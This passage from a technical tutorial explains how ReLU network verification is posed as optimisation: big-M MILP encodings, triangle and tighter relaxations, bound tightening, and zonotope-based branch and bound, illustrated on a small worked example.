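# Optimisation formulations for verifying and comparing ReLU neural networks

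## How a safety question becomes an optimisation problem

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove statements about a trained network for every input in a given set. These statements usually concern safety, for example that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft, or that a slight change to a photograph of a road sign never changes the class the network assigns it. Testing cannot prove such a statement because the set contains infinitely many inputs. In principle, we can determine whether the statement holds by using optimisation to compute the worst output the network produces anywhere in the set, which also shows how bad the worst case is.

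### ReLU networks and their properties

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each entry. In a ReLU network the hidden units use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With Wᵢ and bᵢ for the weights and biases of layer i, a network of k layers computes

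z₀ = x,  zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k − 1,  f(x) = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

A unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. For all inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive units, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant zero, so the whole network is a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant). These inputs form a polytope, a convex region with flat faces. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces.

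A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show this:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1].

Up to x = −0.5, both units are inactive and f is zero. Between −0.5 and 0.25, only the first unit is active, so f(x) = x + 0.5, which rises to 0.75. Beyond 0.25, both are active and f(x) = 1 − x, which falls to 0 at x = 1. Let the safety property be f(x) ≤ 0.8. It holds with a margin of 0.05, since the maximum of f is 0.75.

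*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2020) writes a property as an implication: if the input x is in X, then the network's output f(x) is in Y. The input set X is usually a box or another polytope, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For the robustness of a classifier, for instance, X contains every input within a distance ε of some image x₀, and Y contains the outputs that give the correct class a higher score than any other. Some properties involve more than a single run of a single network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) formally specifies fairness, where two applicants who differ only in sensitive features must receive the same decision, and the equivalence of two classifiers, where both must choose the same class on every input in a set.

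A verifier is an algorithm that takes the network, X and Y and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated"; Liu and colleagues also require that its "violated" be correct. Some papers use "complete" to mean only that "violated" is always correct. The example network shows how a sound verifier can fail to be complete. Suppose the verifier bounds the two units separately. The first is at most 1.5 on [−1, 1] and the second is at least 0, so f(x) ≤ 1.5. This bound is valid and quick to compute, but it is above 0.8, so a verifier that stops there can only return "unknown".

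### From a property to an optimum and back

Suppose that Y is a polytope, described by linear conditions aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ (these bᵢ are limits on the output, unrelated to the biases). Define the violation of an output y as

v(y) = maxᵢ (aᵢᵀy − bᵢ).

This number is positive exactly when y breaks at least one condition, and its size is the amount by which y breaks the worst one. The property therefore holds exactly when the largest value of v(f(x)) over all x in X is at most zero. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021), which presents an optimiser for ReLU networks with few inputs, describes running the check either as one search with v as the objective or as a separate search for each condition. In the example there is one condition, the violation is f(x) − 0.8, and its maximum is −0.05. If a property requires a strict inequality, as when the correct class must beat the others outright, the maximum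 must be strictly below zero. Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative, so papers use either form.

The reverse direction needs only a complete verifier. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as bisection, starting with a lower and an upper bound on the unknown maximum p\*. At each step, the verifier checks whether f(x) ≤ d for every x in X, where d is the midpoint of the two bounds. Then d replaces the upper bound if the property holds, or the lower bound if it fails, which halves the interval.

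For the example network, f(0) = 0.5 gives a lower bound and the crude estimate above gives an upper bound of 1.5. The query at d = 1 returns "holds", which leaves [0.5, 1]. The query at 0.75 also returns "holds", which leaves [0.5, 0.75]. The query at 0.625 returns "violated", which leaves [0.625, 0.75]. The lower bound then approaches 0.75 but never reaches it, so users of the method set an optimality gap, the distance between the two bounds at which they stop. Fourteen queries bring the gap below 0.0001, the tolerance that Strong and colleagues used in their experiments. The same procedure finds the smallest input change that causes a failure if d is a radius around x₀ and the query asks whether a failure exists within it.

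Answering a yes/no safety question and finding an optimum are about equally hard, because one optimisation answers the yes/no question, and a modest number of yes/no queries can locate an optimum to within any tolerance. In practice, each query repeats much of the previous query's search, so Strong and colleagues proposed building the objective into the verifier's branch-and-bound search instead.

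### What the optimum adds to a yes or a no

A verifier that returns "holds" for f(x) ≤ 0.8 does not show how close the network came to the limit. The maximum, 0.75, determines which limits hold, so 0.76 would hold and 0.74 would fail. It occurs at x = 0.25, the input that comes closest to exceeding 0.8. The maximum is most useful when nobody knows in advance which limit to check. Strong and colleagues give the example of a network that steers a car from camera images. An engineer may want to know how far the wheel could turn by mistake if every pixel has an error of up to 5 per cent. The answer must be fairly tight to be useful, because a proof that the most extreme angle lies between −40 and 80 degrees would support few conclusions about the car.

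A yes/no answer also omits the distance to the nearest failure. In the same paper, the team searched for the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and changes of at most 0.05 per pixel. On the same network, a change of 0.001 was enough for one image, while another took 0.048, or about 12 steps on the usual 256-step grey scale. A yes/no query at 0.05 returns "violated" for both.

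### Why an attack bounds the optimum from one side only

Gradient-based methods look for bad inputs much faster. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the objective at a starting input and takes one step in that direction, to the boundary of the input set. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and moves back into the set whenever it leaves. Both methods are local because each step uses only the gradient at the current input.

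On the example network the first method, started at x = 0, sees a slope of +1 and jumps to x = 1, where f is 0 and lower than at the start. The second, started at x = −0.8, sees a slope of zero and never moves. Started at x = 0 with small steps it does well and ends near the peak, but nothing in the run certifies that there is no higher peak elsewhere. Every input that an attack reaches has an output the network really produces, so its value is a lower bound on the maximum. To prove a property one needs an upper bound, and no number of attacks supplies it. If the limit in the example were 0.7, the failures would occupy the strip between 0.2 and 0.3, a twentieth of the input range, and an attack that came to rest outside it would give no hint of them. (For the smallest failing change the sides swap. An attack that finds a failure at some distance shows that the minimum is no larger, and only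 a proof can show that it is no smaller.)

Strong and colleagues compared the maxima found by three gradient-based methods with the true maxima, on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and for locating an aircraft on a taxiway. The best of the three, a quasi-Newton method called LBFGS, followed the true values closely, but on some queries the gap between the approximate methods and the optimum was substantial. The median run took between 0.13 and 0.35 seconds, depending on the method, whereas the exact solvers had a limit of two hours per query. It therefore seems sensible to try a gradient-based attack first and to attempt a proof only if the attack finds no counterexample.

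### The yes/no question is NP-complete

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. In 2017, Katz and colleagues claimed that deciding whether X contains an input whose output breaks the property is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

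The first half requires a short certificate. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern, which specifies which units are active, instead of the offending input. That input is a vector of real numbers, and the original proof did not show that a few digits suffice to write it down. Once the pattern is fixed, all the remaining constraints are linear, so solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints and objective, solvable in polynomial time) determines whether any input with that pattern breaks the property. The example has four patterns. The maximum is 0 with both units inactive, 0.75 with only the first active, and 0.75 with both active. No input has the fourth pattern, because it would need x ≤ −0.5 and x > 0.25 together. Four linear programs thus prove that the optimum is 0.75. But n units have 2ⁿ patterns, and the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance benchmark,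 have 300 units each, so each network has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

The second half shows hardness by turning a logical formula into a network whose inputs represent true/false variables. Small groups of ReLUs compute NOT, OR and AND. Because an input may be any number between 0 and 1, each one also feeds a gadget that computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½. This equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the output condition requires it to be zero. A suitable input then exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

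Having few inputs doesn't make the problem easy by itself either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with one input in [0, 1] and only four units per layer, if the depth can grow. The example network is therefore easy because it is small, not because it has a single input. The paper also shows that the universal form of the question, whether every input satisfies the condition, is coNP-complete. One bad input is enough to refute that claim, but there may be no short proof that it holds.

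Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also show that a network with ℓ layers, at most n units per hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and that under a standard assumption no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case than going through the pieces one by one. Soltanalian (2026), in the technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, argues that this hardness does not depend on weights that line up exactly, because the worst case stays hard when small random noise is added to every weight, again under a standard assumption.

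These results all concern networks built to be difficult, so we can infer little from them about a given trained network. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for mixed-integer linear programs between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Strong and colleagues tested three exact solvers on 785 queries about networks of at most 800 units, and at least one solver finished within the two-hour limit on 522 of them. That is a respectable share, but these networks are tiny by current standards.

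### The formulations

Properties that involve two networks or two inputs can also be written as worst-case problems. In the noise buffer problem, for example, f₁ might generate the images that a controller f₂ sees, and z, drawn from a set Z, is an error introduced between them. Fairness and sensitivity compare two runs of one network, where sensitivity is the largest ratio of output change to input change (the Lipschitz constant). These comparisons stay in the same complexity class as the single-network question. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that exact equivalence of two ReLU networks, monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output) and non-interference (a private part of the input never affects the output) are all coNP-complete.

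| Formulation | What varies | Objective | Property it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output over an input set | x in X | min or max g(f(x)) | f(x) stays in Y |
| Smallest failing change | x with f(x) outside Y | min ‖x − x₀‖ | no failure within a given radius of x₀ |
| Noise buffer | x in X, z in Z | min g(f₂(f₁(x) + z)) | f₂ stays safe despite errors z |
| Network difference | x in X | max ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ | outputs differ by at most ε |
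| Decision difference | x in X | max lead in f₂ over the class f₁ chooses | both choose the same class |
| Two runs of one network | related x, x′ in X | max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ | fairness, bounded sensitivity |

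## Writing a ReLU network as exact constraints

Every formulation in the table above contains at least one network as a constraint, because the output must be what the network computes from x. The weights and biases of each layer give linear equations, which any optimisation solver accepts. The ReLUs are harder because each one is a choice between two linear rules, the constant zero and the identity. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, can express this choice. Here those variables are binary (0 or 1).

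### One binary variable per unit

Let s be the input to a unit and z its output, and suppose that l ≤ s ≤ u for every x in X, with l < 0 < u. Add a binary variable δ, which will be 1 when the unit is active, and require

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ uδ,  z ≤ s − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and then z ≥ s forces s ≤ 0. The fourth constraint becomes 0 ≤ s − l, which already holds because l is a lower bound on s. If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes z ≤ s, so z = s, and then z ≥ 0 forces s ≥ 0. The third becomes z ≤ u, which also already holds. Each value of δ therefore gives exactly one of the two rules. Conversely, every pair (s, max(0, s)) satisfies the constraints for some δ, and for both values if s = 0. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves this equivalence and extends it to a whole network by applying it unit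 by unit.

Practitioners call this the big-M encoding, because u and −l act as a large number M that switches a constraint off. In the example network the first unit's input, x + 0.5, lies in [−0.5, 1.5] and the second unit's input, 2x − 0.5, lies in [−2.5, 1.5]. The maximum of f is then the optimum of this problem:

maximise z₁ − z₂ subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,
z₁ ≥ 0,  z₁ ≥ x + 0.5,  z₁ ≤ 1.5δ₁,  z₁ ≤ x + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − δ₁),
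z₂ ≥ 0,  z₂ ≥ 2x − 0.5,  z₂ ≤ 1.5δ₂,  z₂ ≤ 2x − 0.5 + 2.5(1 − δ₂),
δ₁ and δ₂ in {0, 1}.

The four settings of (δ₁, δ₂) are the four activation patterns, so the optimum is again 0.75. A solver can often rule out many settings at once, which is an advantage over listing the patterns.

This encoding assumes that l and u are valid bounds, and a single wrong one can make a verifier unsound. Suppose someone enters u = 0.5 for the first unit instead of the correct 1.5. The constraints then require x + 0.5 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.5, which excludes every input above 0. The largest remaining value of f is 0.5, at x = 0, so a verifier using these constraints would return "holds" for the false property f ≤ 0.6.

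### The triangle relaxation

A solver rarely tries every setting of the binary variables. It first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This easier problem, called a relaxation, admits every solution of the original, so its maximum is an upper bound on the original's maximum.

To see what the relaxation allows for a single unit, we can eliminate δ, as Gokavarapu does. The constraint z ≤ uδ means that δ ≥ z/u. The other upper constraint is z ≤ s − l + lδ, and since l is negative, a smaller δ leaves more room for z. The most permissive choice is therefore δ = z/u. Substituting it gives z ≤ s − l + lz/u, which rearranges to

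z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, this describes a triangle in the (s, z) plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, so the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph between l and u. No convex relaxation that uses only the range of s can be tighter.

On the example network, the triangle gives z₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 1). The second unit enters f with a minus sign, so only its lower bounds, z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 2x − 0.5, matter. The largest value of z₁ − z₂ occurs at x = 0.25, where z₁ can reach 0.9375 while z₂ is 0. This is well below the interval bound of 1.5, which took each unit's extreme at a different x, while the linear program uses the same x for both. But 0.9375 is still above 0.8, so the property f ≤ 0.8 is not yet proven, although it is true.

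Anyone can check the bound of 0.9375 by hand. Multiplying z₂ ≥ 2x − 0.5 by 3/8 and z₂ ≥ 0 by 5/8, then adding the results, gives z₂ ≥ 0.75x − 0.1875. Subtracting this from z₁ ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 cancels x and leaves z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.9375. Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers output such multipliers as exact fractions at every step, so that a small independent program can confirm the proof even if the solver works with rounded numbers.

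The same trick finishes the proof once δ₁ is binary again. If δ₁ = 0, then z₁ = 0 and f ≤ 0. If δ₁ = 1, then z₁ = x + 0.5, and averaging the two lower limits on z₂ gives z₂ ≥ x − 0.25, so f ≤ 0.75. Neither case uses δ₂.

Loose bounds, unlike wrong ones, leave the encoding exact, but they weaken its linear relaxation. If l = −100 and u = 100 for the first unit, the MILP still has the optimum 0.75, but the linear program's bound rises from 0.9375 to 50.375. The solver must then search to prove what a better bound would have proved immediately. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses the standard encoding with a single constant M, the larger of |l| and |u|, in both upper constraints. Even this small simplification weakens the relaxation. For the first unit, M = 1.5 and the bound on f rises from 0.9375 to 1.125.

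Two early verifiers set these constants differently. NSVerify, which uses Lomuscio and Maganti's 2017 encoding, uses one constant large enough for all units and looks for any input that violates the property. MIPVerify, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, first computes separate bounds for each unit and then searches for the smallest input change that causes a failure. According to Xu and colleagues, MIPVerify's preprocessing shrinks the search space by at least an order of magnitude.

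### Stable units and staged bounds

A unit is stable if l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, meaning that it is always active or always inactive on X. A stable unit needs no binary variable. If X is [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1], the first unit of the example network has an input of at least 0.5, so z₁ = x + 0.5 throughout and δ₁ is unnecessary. When every unit in a layer is stable, one can multiply the layer's weights into those of the next and delete the layer, as Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. Tighter bounds can therefore remove binary variables as well as shrink the triangles.

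Verifiers usually start with interval arithmetic. If the previous layer's outputs zⱼ lie in [pⱼ, qⱼ], then the input s = b + Σ wⱼzⱼ satisfies

b + Σ min(wⱼpⱼ, wⱼqⱼ) ≤ s ≤ b + Σ max(wⱼpⱼ, wⱼqⱼ).

Replacing any negative limit with zero gives the range of the unit's output, which is then used to calculate the next layer's bounds. This takes very little computation, but each sum sets every zⱼ to its worst value, even if no single input produces all those values together. The errors compound, and Plate and colleagues find that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth.

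The next stage solves two linear programs for each unit, one to minimise s and one to maximise it, with the other ReLUs replaced by their triangle relaxations. Plate and colleagues tested this on 1,080 small networks that they had trained to imitate standard test functions, each with two inputs and up to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 units. Compared with intervals, the linear programs cut the average distance between l and u by about 46% and raised the share of stable units by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that the solver finished with both sets of bounds, the time needed to find a network's minimum fell by 43%, but the number of problems finished within the five-minute limit hardly changed.

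Keeping the earlier units' binary variables in these subproblems gives the exact range of s. Suppose the example network had a further layer containing a unit with input f(x) − 0.8. Intervals give this input an upper bound of 0.7 and the linear program gives 0.1375, so with either bound the unit would need a binary variable. The MILP gives −0.05, which shows that the unit is never active. However, computing each such bound is itself a verification problem, and every unit needs two. Plate and colleagues, who cite two earlier studies of the method, say that the effort of solving these MILPs quickly outweighs the effort saved later, and they leave the method out of their experiments. A compromise is to use small MILPs, in which only a few of the earlier units keep a binary variable.

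Rescaling a network's weights can shrink the constants without tightening the relaxation. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and its outgoing weights by 1/c, leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues choose these factors to make the weights as small as possible overall, and in a ten-layer network this reduced the constants in the hidden layers to roughly the level that linear programs achieve. But s, z, l and u all shrink by the same factor, so the relaxation is the same problem with rescaled variables. It gives the same bound on the output, so any saving in time must come from the solver's numerical behaviour or its heuristics.

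Training also affects how many units are stable. Xiao and colleagues (2019) added a penalty for units whose bounds have opposite signs, which made their networks faster to verify. This only helps someone who controls the training, and it can reduce accuracy. The number of units is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) tests two image classifiers with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on branch and bound (a search that splits a problem into parts and bounds each one). The first classifier has 107,496 ReLUs, and its developers had trained it to be easy to verify. The verifier decided every case in about two seconds per image, although the network classified only 29 per cent of images correctly. The second has 500 ReLUs, had no such training and is 99 per cent accurate on an easier set of images.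 The verifier left half of its cases undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

### Tighter formulations

The triangle is the tightest relaxation only if we treat s as a single number. Usually s is a weighted sum of several outputs from the previous layer, whose ranges we also know. For example, if a unit has z = max(0, y₁ + y₂), where y₁ and y₂ lie in [−1, 1], its input lies in [−2, 2], so the triangle gives z ≤ 1 + (y₁ + y₂)/2. At y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1 this allows z = 1, although the true output is 0. The smallest convex set containing all possible triples (y₁, y₂, z) instead has two upper limits, z ≤ 1 + y₁ and z ≤ 1 + y₂, whose average is the triangle's limit. At the same point, the second of these forces z = 0.

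With many inputs the number of such limits can grow exponentially. Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied an extended formulation that obtains the same tightness by adding variables. It splits the unit's input vector y, with p ≤ y ≤ q, into an inactive part y⁰ and an active part y¹, and requires

y = y⁰ + y¹,  (1 − δ)p ≤ y⁰ ≤ (1 − δ)q,  δp ≤ y¹ ≤ δq,
wᵀy⁰ + (1 − δ)b ≤ 0,  z = wᵀy¹ + δb ≥ 0.

If δ = 0, the active part vanishes and z = 0. If δ = 1, the inactive part vanishes and z = wᵀy + b. If δ is allowed to be fractional, the constraints still describe the smallest convex set for that unit. This formulation needs one extra continuous variable for each input of each unit, since y⁰ follows from y and y¹. Between two layers of 100 units, that is 10,000 extra variables.

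Tsay and colleagues (2021) offer a range of formulations between the big-M encoding and the extended formulation. They divide a unit's inputs into N groups and split only the weighted sum of each group into an active and an inactive part. Using one group gives the same relaxation as the big-M encoding, and using one group per input gives a relaxation as tight as that of the extended formulation. For the layer of 100 units, four groups per unit would add 400 variables, compared with 10,000 for the extended formulation.

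Plate and colleagues report that the extended formulation's extra tightness did not significantly improve solving time in Anderson's own experiments, and that Tsay's intermediate versions did better in some applications. This can happen because a solver solves a linear program at every step of its search, and a tighter formulation reduces the number of steps but makes each one slower. The same thing happens elsewhere in integer programming. In *FormuEvo*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested formulations of the travelling salesman problem. The one with the tightest known relaxation solved none of 100 hard instances within ten minutes, while a simpler formulation from 1978 solved all of them.

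Yuan and colleagues therefore searched directly for fast formulations. They used a language model to write and revise formulations as computer programs, ran each one on a solver and kept the fastest. On a set of 100 network verification problems, changing only the formulation cut the average time (a shifted geometric mean) from 69.5 seconds, with the standard formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, to 21.4 seconds, and raised the number solved within ten minutes from 71 to 86. The search accepted a formulation if its optimal values matched the known ones on test instances. This check can expose errors but cannot prove that a formulation is correct, so the new one would need a proof, like the two-case check for δ, before anyone relied on it for a safety claim.

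### Keeping fewer binary variables

In the example network, only the first unit needed its binary variable. The table shows the upper bound on f for each way of treating the two units.

| First unit | Second unit | Binary variables | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| interval | interval | 0 | 1.5 |
| triangle | triangle | 0 | 0.9375 |
| triangle | exact | 1 | 0.9375 |
| exact | triangle | 1 | 0.75 |
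| exact | exact | 2 | 0.75 |

Liao and colleagues build a verifier on this observation. They go through the network layer by layer and bound each unit's input with a partial MILP, in which K of the earlier units keep a binary variable and the rest use only the triangle relaxation. In the worst case each bound takes 2ᴷ linear programs, however many units are unstable, and the hard part is choosing the K units.

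Their method solves the linear program once and measures how far each unit's output in the solution lies from the true ReLU value. For a unit that feeds the target directly with weight w, the score is w(z − max(0, s)), where s and z are the unit's input and output in that solution. In the example, the first unit scores 0.9375 − 0.75 = 0.1875, which is exactly how much the bound falls when δ₁ becomes binary. The second scores 0. An earlier rule by Huang and colleagues ranks units by |w|(u − l), which gives 2 for the first unit and 4 for the second, so it picks the wrong one. For units two layers back, Liao and colleagues carry the correction forward through the intervening layer. They prove that the resulting score is never less than the improvement, so making a unit with a score of zero exact does not improve the bound on its own.

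On a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, four units chosen by this score gave bounds as tight, on average, as 24 units chosen by Huang's rule. The published comparison covers one image, but Liao and colleagues say that others show a similar pattern. Their full verifier first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit, then uses partial MILPs on the images left undecided. Across six networks that are hard to verify, it left between 8 and 15 per cent of images undecided, compared with between 20 and 58 per cent for α,β-CROWN alone with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Its average time per image was between 46 seconds and about seven minutes. A MILP with every unstable unit binary is complete, unlike the partial MILPs, but it did much worse. On the network with 500 ReLUs, it verified 40 per cent of images with a limit of 10,000 seconds, whereas attacks had left up to 90 per cent possibly robust.

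Xu and colleagues remove binary variables while keeping the formulation exact. Their argument starts from the identity max(0, s) = (s + |s|)/2 and depends on the sign of a unit's outgoing weight. When we maximise the output and the weight is negative, the optimum makes z as small as the constraints allow, and the smallest z in the triangle is the true ReLU value. The second unit of the example therefore needs no binary variable when we maximise f. When we minimise f, the same argument applies to positive weights, so the first unit needs none. Computing both bounds takes two binary variables in total, compared with four in the standard encoding.

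This halving works only in the last hidden layer, because the outputs of earlier layers enter further constraints and not just the objective. Xu and colleagues claim that, unless P = NP, no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables than theirs. This can only hold in the worst case, because a network with one input and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 linear pieces, and seven binary variables are enough to number them.

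They compared their encoding with the standard one on ten networks, using 100 images for each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per run. Their encoding settled one to six more images per network. Average time fell by 1.8 to 23.5 per cent counting runs that hit the limit as 2,000 seconds, and by 10 to 34 per cent excluding those runs. On seven hard cases with a limit of 20,000 seconds, the reduction was larger, between about a fifth and three fifths.

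To extend the saving to earlier layers, Xu and colleagues built a verifier called LayerABS, which treats each layer in turn as if it were the last. It first tries linear bounds, which are quick to compute, then exact constraints for the last two layers only, and finally exact constraints everywhere. On six networks, it ran out of time on 10 to 25 images in 100, compared with 20 to 47 for MIPVerify. Most of that advantage seems to come from trying the methods in this order, because when the team put the standard encoding back into LayerABS and changed nothing else, the new encoding was faster by only 2.8 to 8.6 per cent in average time and avoided at most two timeouts per network.

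## Bounding the optimum and searching for it

The triangle relaxation proves that the example network never exceeds 0.9375, and the network reaches 0.75 at x = 0.25. The safety limit of 0.8 lies between these two values, so they don't establish whether the property holds. Verifiers close such gaps by splitting the problem into parts. A relaxation is usually tighter on a smaller part, because each unit's input has a narrower range there and some units become stable.

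### Branch and bound

Branch and bound needs three functions. When we maximise, Split divides a problem into smaller ones, UpperBound returns a number that the objective cannot exceed on a part, and LowerBound returns a value that the objective attains there. A relaxation supplies the upper bound. A single run of the network, at any input in the part, supplies the lower one. (In a minimisation the two bounds trade places.)

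The algorithm keeps the parts in a priority queue, with the highest upper bound at the front. At each step it removes the front part, splits it, bounds the pieces and adds them to the queue. It also records the best value that any input has attained so far. The true maximum lies between this value and the highest upper bound in the queue, and the search stops once the difference between the two, called the optimality gap, is within a chosen tolerance. A part whose upper bound is below the best attained value is never split, because the search stops before that part reaches the front.

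Splitting the part with the highest bound first makes sense because the overall bound cannot fall while that part remains unsplit. If only a yes or no answer is required, the search can stop sooner, once every upper bound is within the limit or an input is found that exceeds it.

ZoPE, Strong and colleagues' optimiser for networks with few inputs, makes simple choices for all three functions. It halves a box across its longest side, evaluates the objective at the centre of each half, and gets the other bound from a zonotope. The team also tried using gradients to choose where to split and which input to evaluate, but neither helped much. They explain that most of the gap usually comes from the relaxation, so evaluating a better input does little to close it.

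### Passing a zonotope through a layer

A zonotope is a set of points of the form

y = c + e₁g₁ + … + eₘgₘ, with every eᵢ in [−1, 1].

The vector c is the zonotope's centre and the vectors gᵢ are its generators. A box is a zonotope with one generator for each of its dimensions. Applying a layer's weights W and biases b to a zonotope gives exactly another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators Wgᵢ.

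The ReLUs need more care. The centre and generators give each unit's range [l, u] directly. Stable units cause no error. For an unstable unit with input s and output z, ZoPE uses the rule of DeepZ, a 2018 verifier by Singh and colleagues:

z = λs + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −lu/(2(u − l)) and e is a new variable in [−1, 1].

As e runs from −1 to 1, z runs from the line λs up to the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, and the true output always lies between these two lines. Each unstable ReLU therefore adds one generator, which represents the error at that unit. The strip is looser than the triangle because it allows some negative outputs that no ReLU can produce, but the result is still a zonotope and can go straight into the next layer.

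On the example network x is simply e₁, so the two units have inputs 0.5 + e₁ and −0.5 + 2e₁. Both are unstable, and the rule gives

z₁ = 0.5625 + 0.75e₁ + 0.1875e₂,
z₂ = 0.28125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.46875e₃,
f = z₁ − z₂ = 0.28125 + 0.1875e₂ − 0.46875e₃.

The terms in e₁ cancel because both units depend on the same x. The last line is largest at e₂ = 1 and e₃ = −1, where it equals 0.9375. In general, the maximum of a linear function aᵀy over a zonotope is aᵀc + Σ|aᵀgᵢ|, so no linear program is needed. The zonotope and the triangle happen to give the same bound for this input range.

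### The search on the example network

Starting from this bound, two splits find the maximum.

| Part | Upper bound from the zonotope | Centre | f at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.9375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After the first split, the best attained value is 0.5 and the highest upper bound is 0.875, which is above the limit of 0.8. f cannot exceed 0.5 on the left half, so only [0, 1] needs further search. Splitting it gives an upper bound of 0.75 on [0, 0.5], and f equals 0.75 at the centre of that interval. The gap is now zero, so the search ends with the maximum, the input that produces it and a proof that f ≤ 0.8.

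The triangle relaxation would have finished one split earlier, because it already gives 0.75 on [0, 1]. But it requires solving a linear program for each part, while the zonotope needs a few additions and multiplications. ZoPE stands for "Zonotope Propagation with Eagerness", where "eagerness" means using little computation on each bound and splitting again.

The gap closed completely only because the peak of f lies at the midpoint of one of the intervals. If the second unit were ReLU(2x − 0.6), the peak would move to x = 0.3, which repeated halving never reaches. The zonotope's bound would then approach the maximum of 0.8 without equalling it. An optimiser of this kind therefore needs a tolerance above zero, and it may never prove a property that holds with no margin.

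### When quick bounds pay

Strong and colleagues tested ZoPE in 2021 and 2022 against the verifiers Marabou, nnenum and ERAN on the first four ACAS Xu properties. Each tool had one processor core and a limit of 300 seconds. ZoPE was about 25 times faster than the next best tool on property 1, but only competitive on properties 2, 3 and 4. Checking property 1 means finding the maximum of a linear function, so the formula above gives every bound. Checking the other three means determining whether the output can enter a polytope, and ZoPE may have to solve a linear program at each step to check whether the zonotope touches it.

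A second experiment had 25 queries, each maximising a linear function of a network with four inputs. The first part of this network generates a camera image of a taxiway from an aircraft's position, its heading and two variables that control the rest of the scene, and the second part steers the aircraft using the image. ZoPE answered all 25 queries in 13.5 seconds, to within a gap of 0.0001. The baseline divided the range of positions and headings into a grid, bounded the units in each cell with zonotopes and then solved one MILP per cell. It took 3,728 seconds with a 3 × 3 grid, 1,171 with 5 × 5, 1,610 with 10 × 10 and 2,473 with 15 × 15. A finer grid makes each MILP easier to solve but increases the number of them. ZoPE solves no MILPs and makes small cells only where the bound is still loose, which probably explains much of the difference in time.

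The ACAS Xu comparison has some weaknesses. By default, nnenum and ERAN use several cores, and ERAN stopped on some instances before its time limit without solving them, for reasons the team could not fully establish. The comparison also left out α,β-CROWN. The factor of 25 therefore applies only to particular versions of three tools in one configuration, although the explanation, that a formula replaces a solver, should also hold for other linear objectives.

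The small number of inputs matters just as much, because halving every side of a box with d dimensions produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes. That is 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. A good rule splits mainly the few dimensions that matter, but Strong and colleagues still expect their method to scale poorly to many inputs.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

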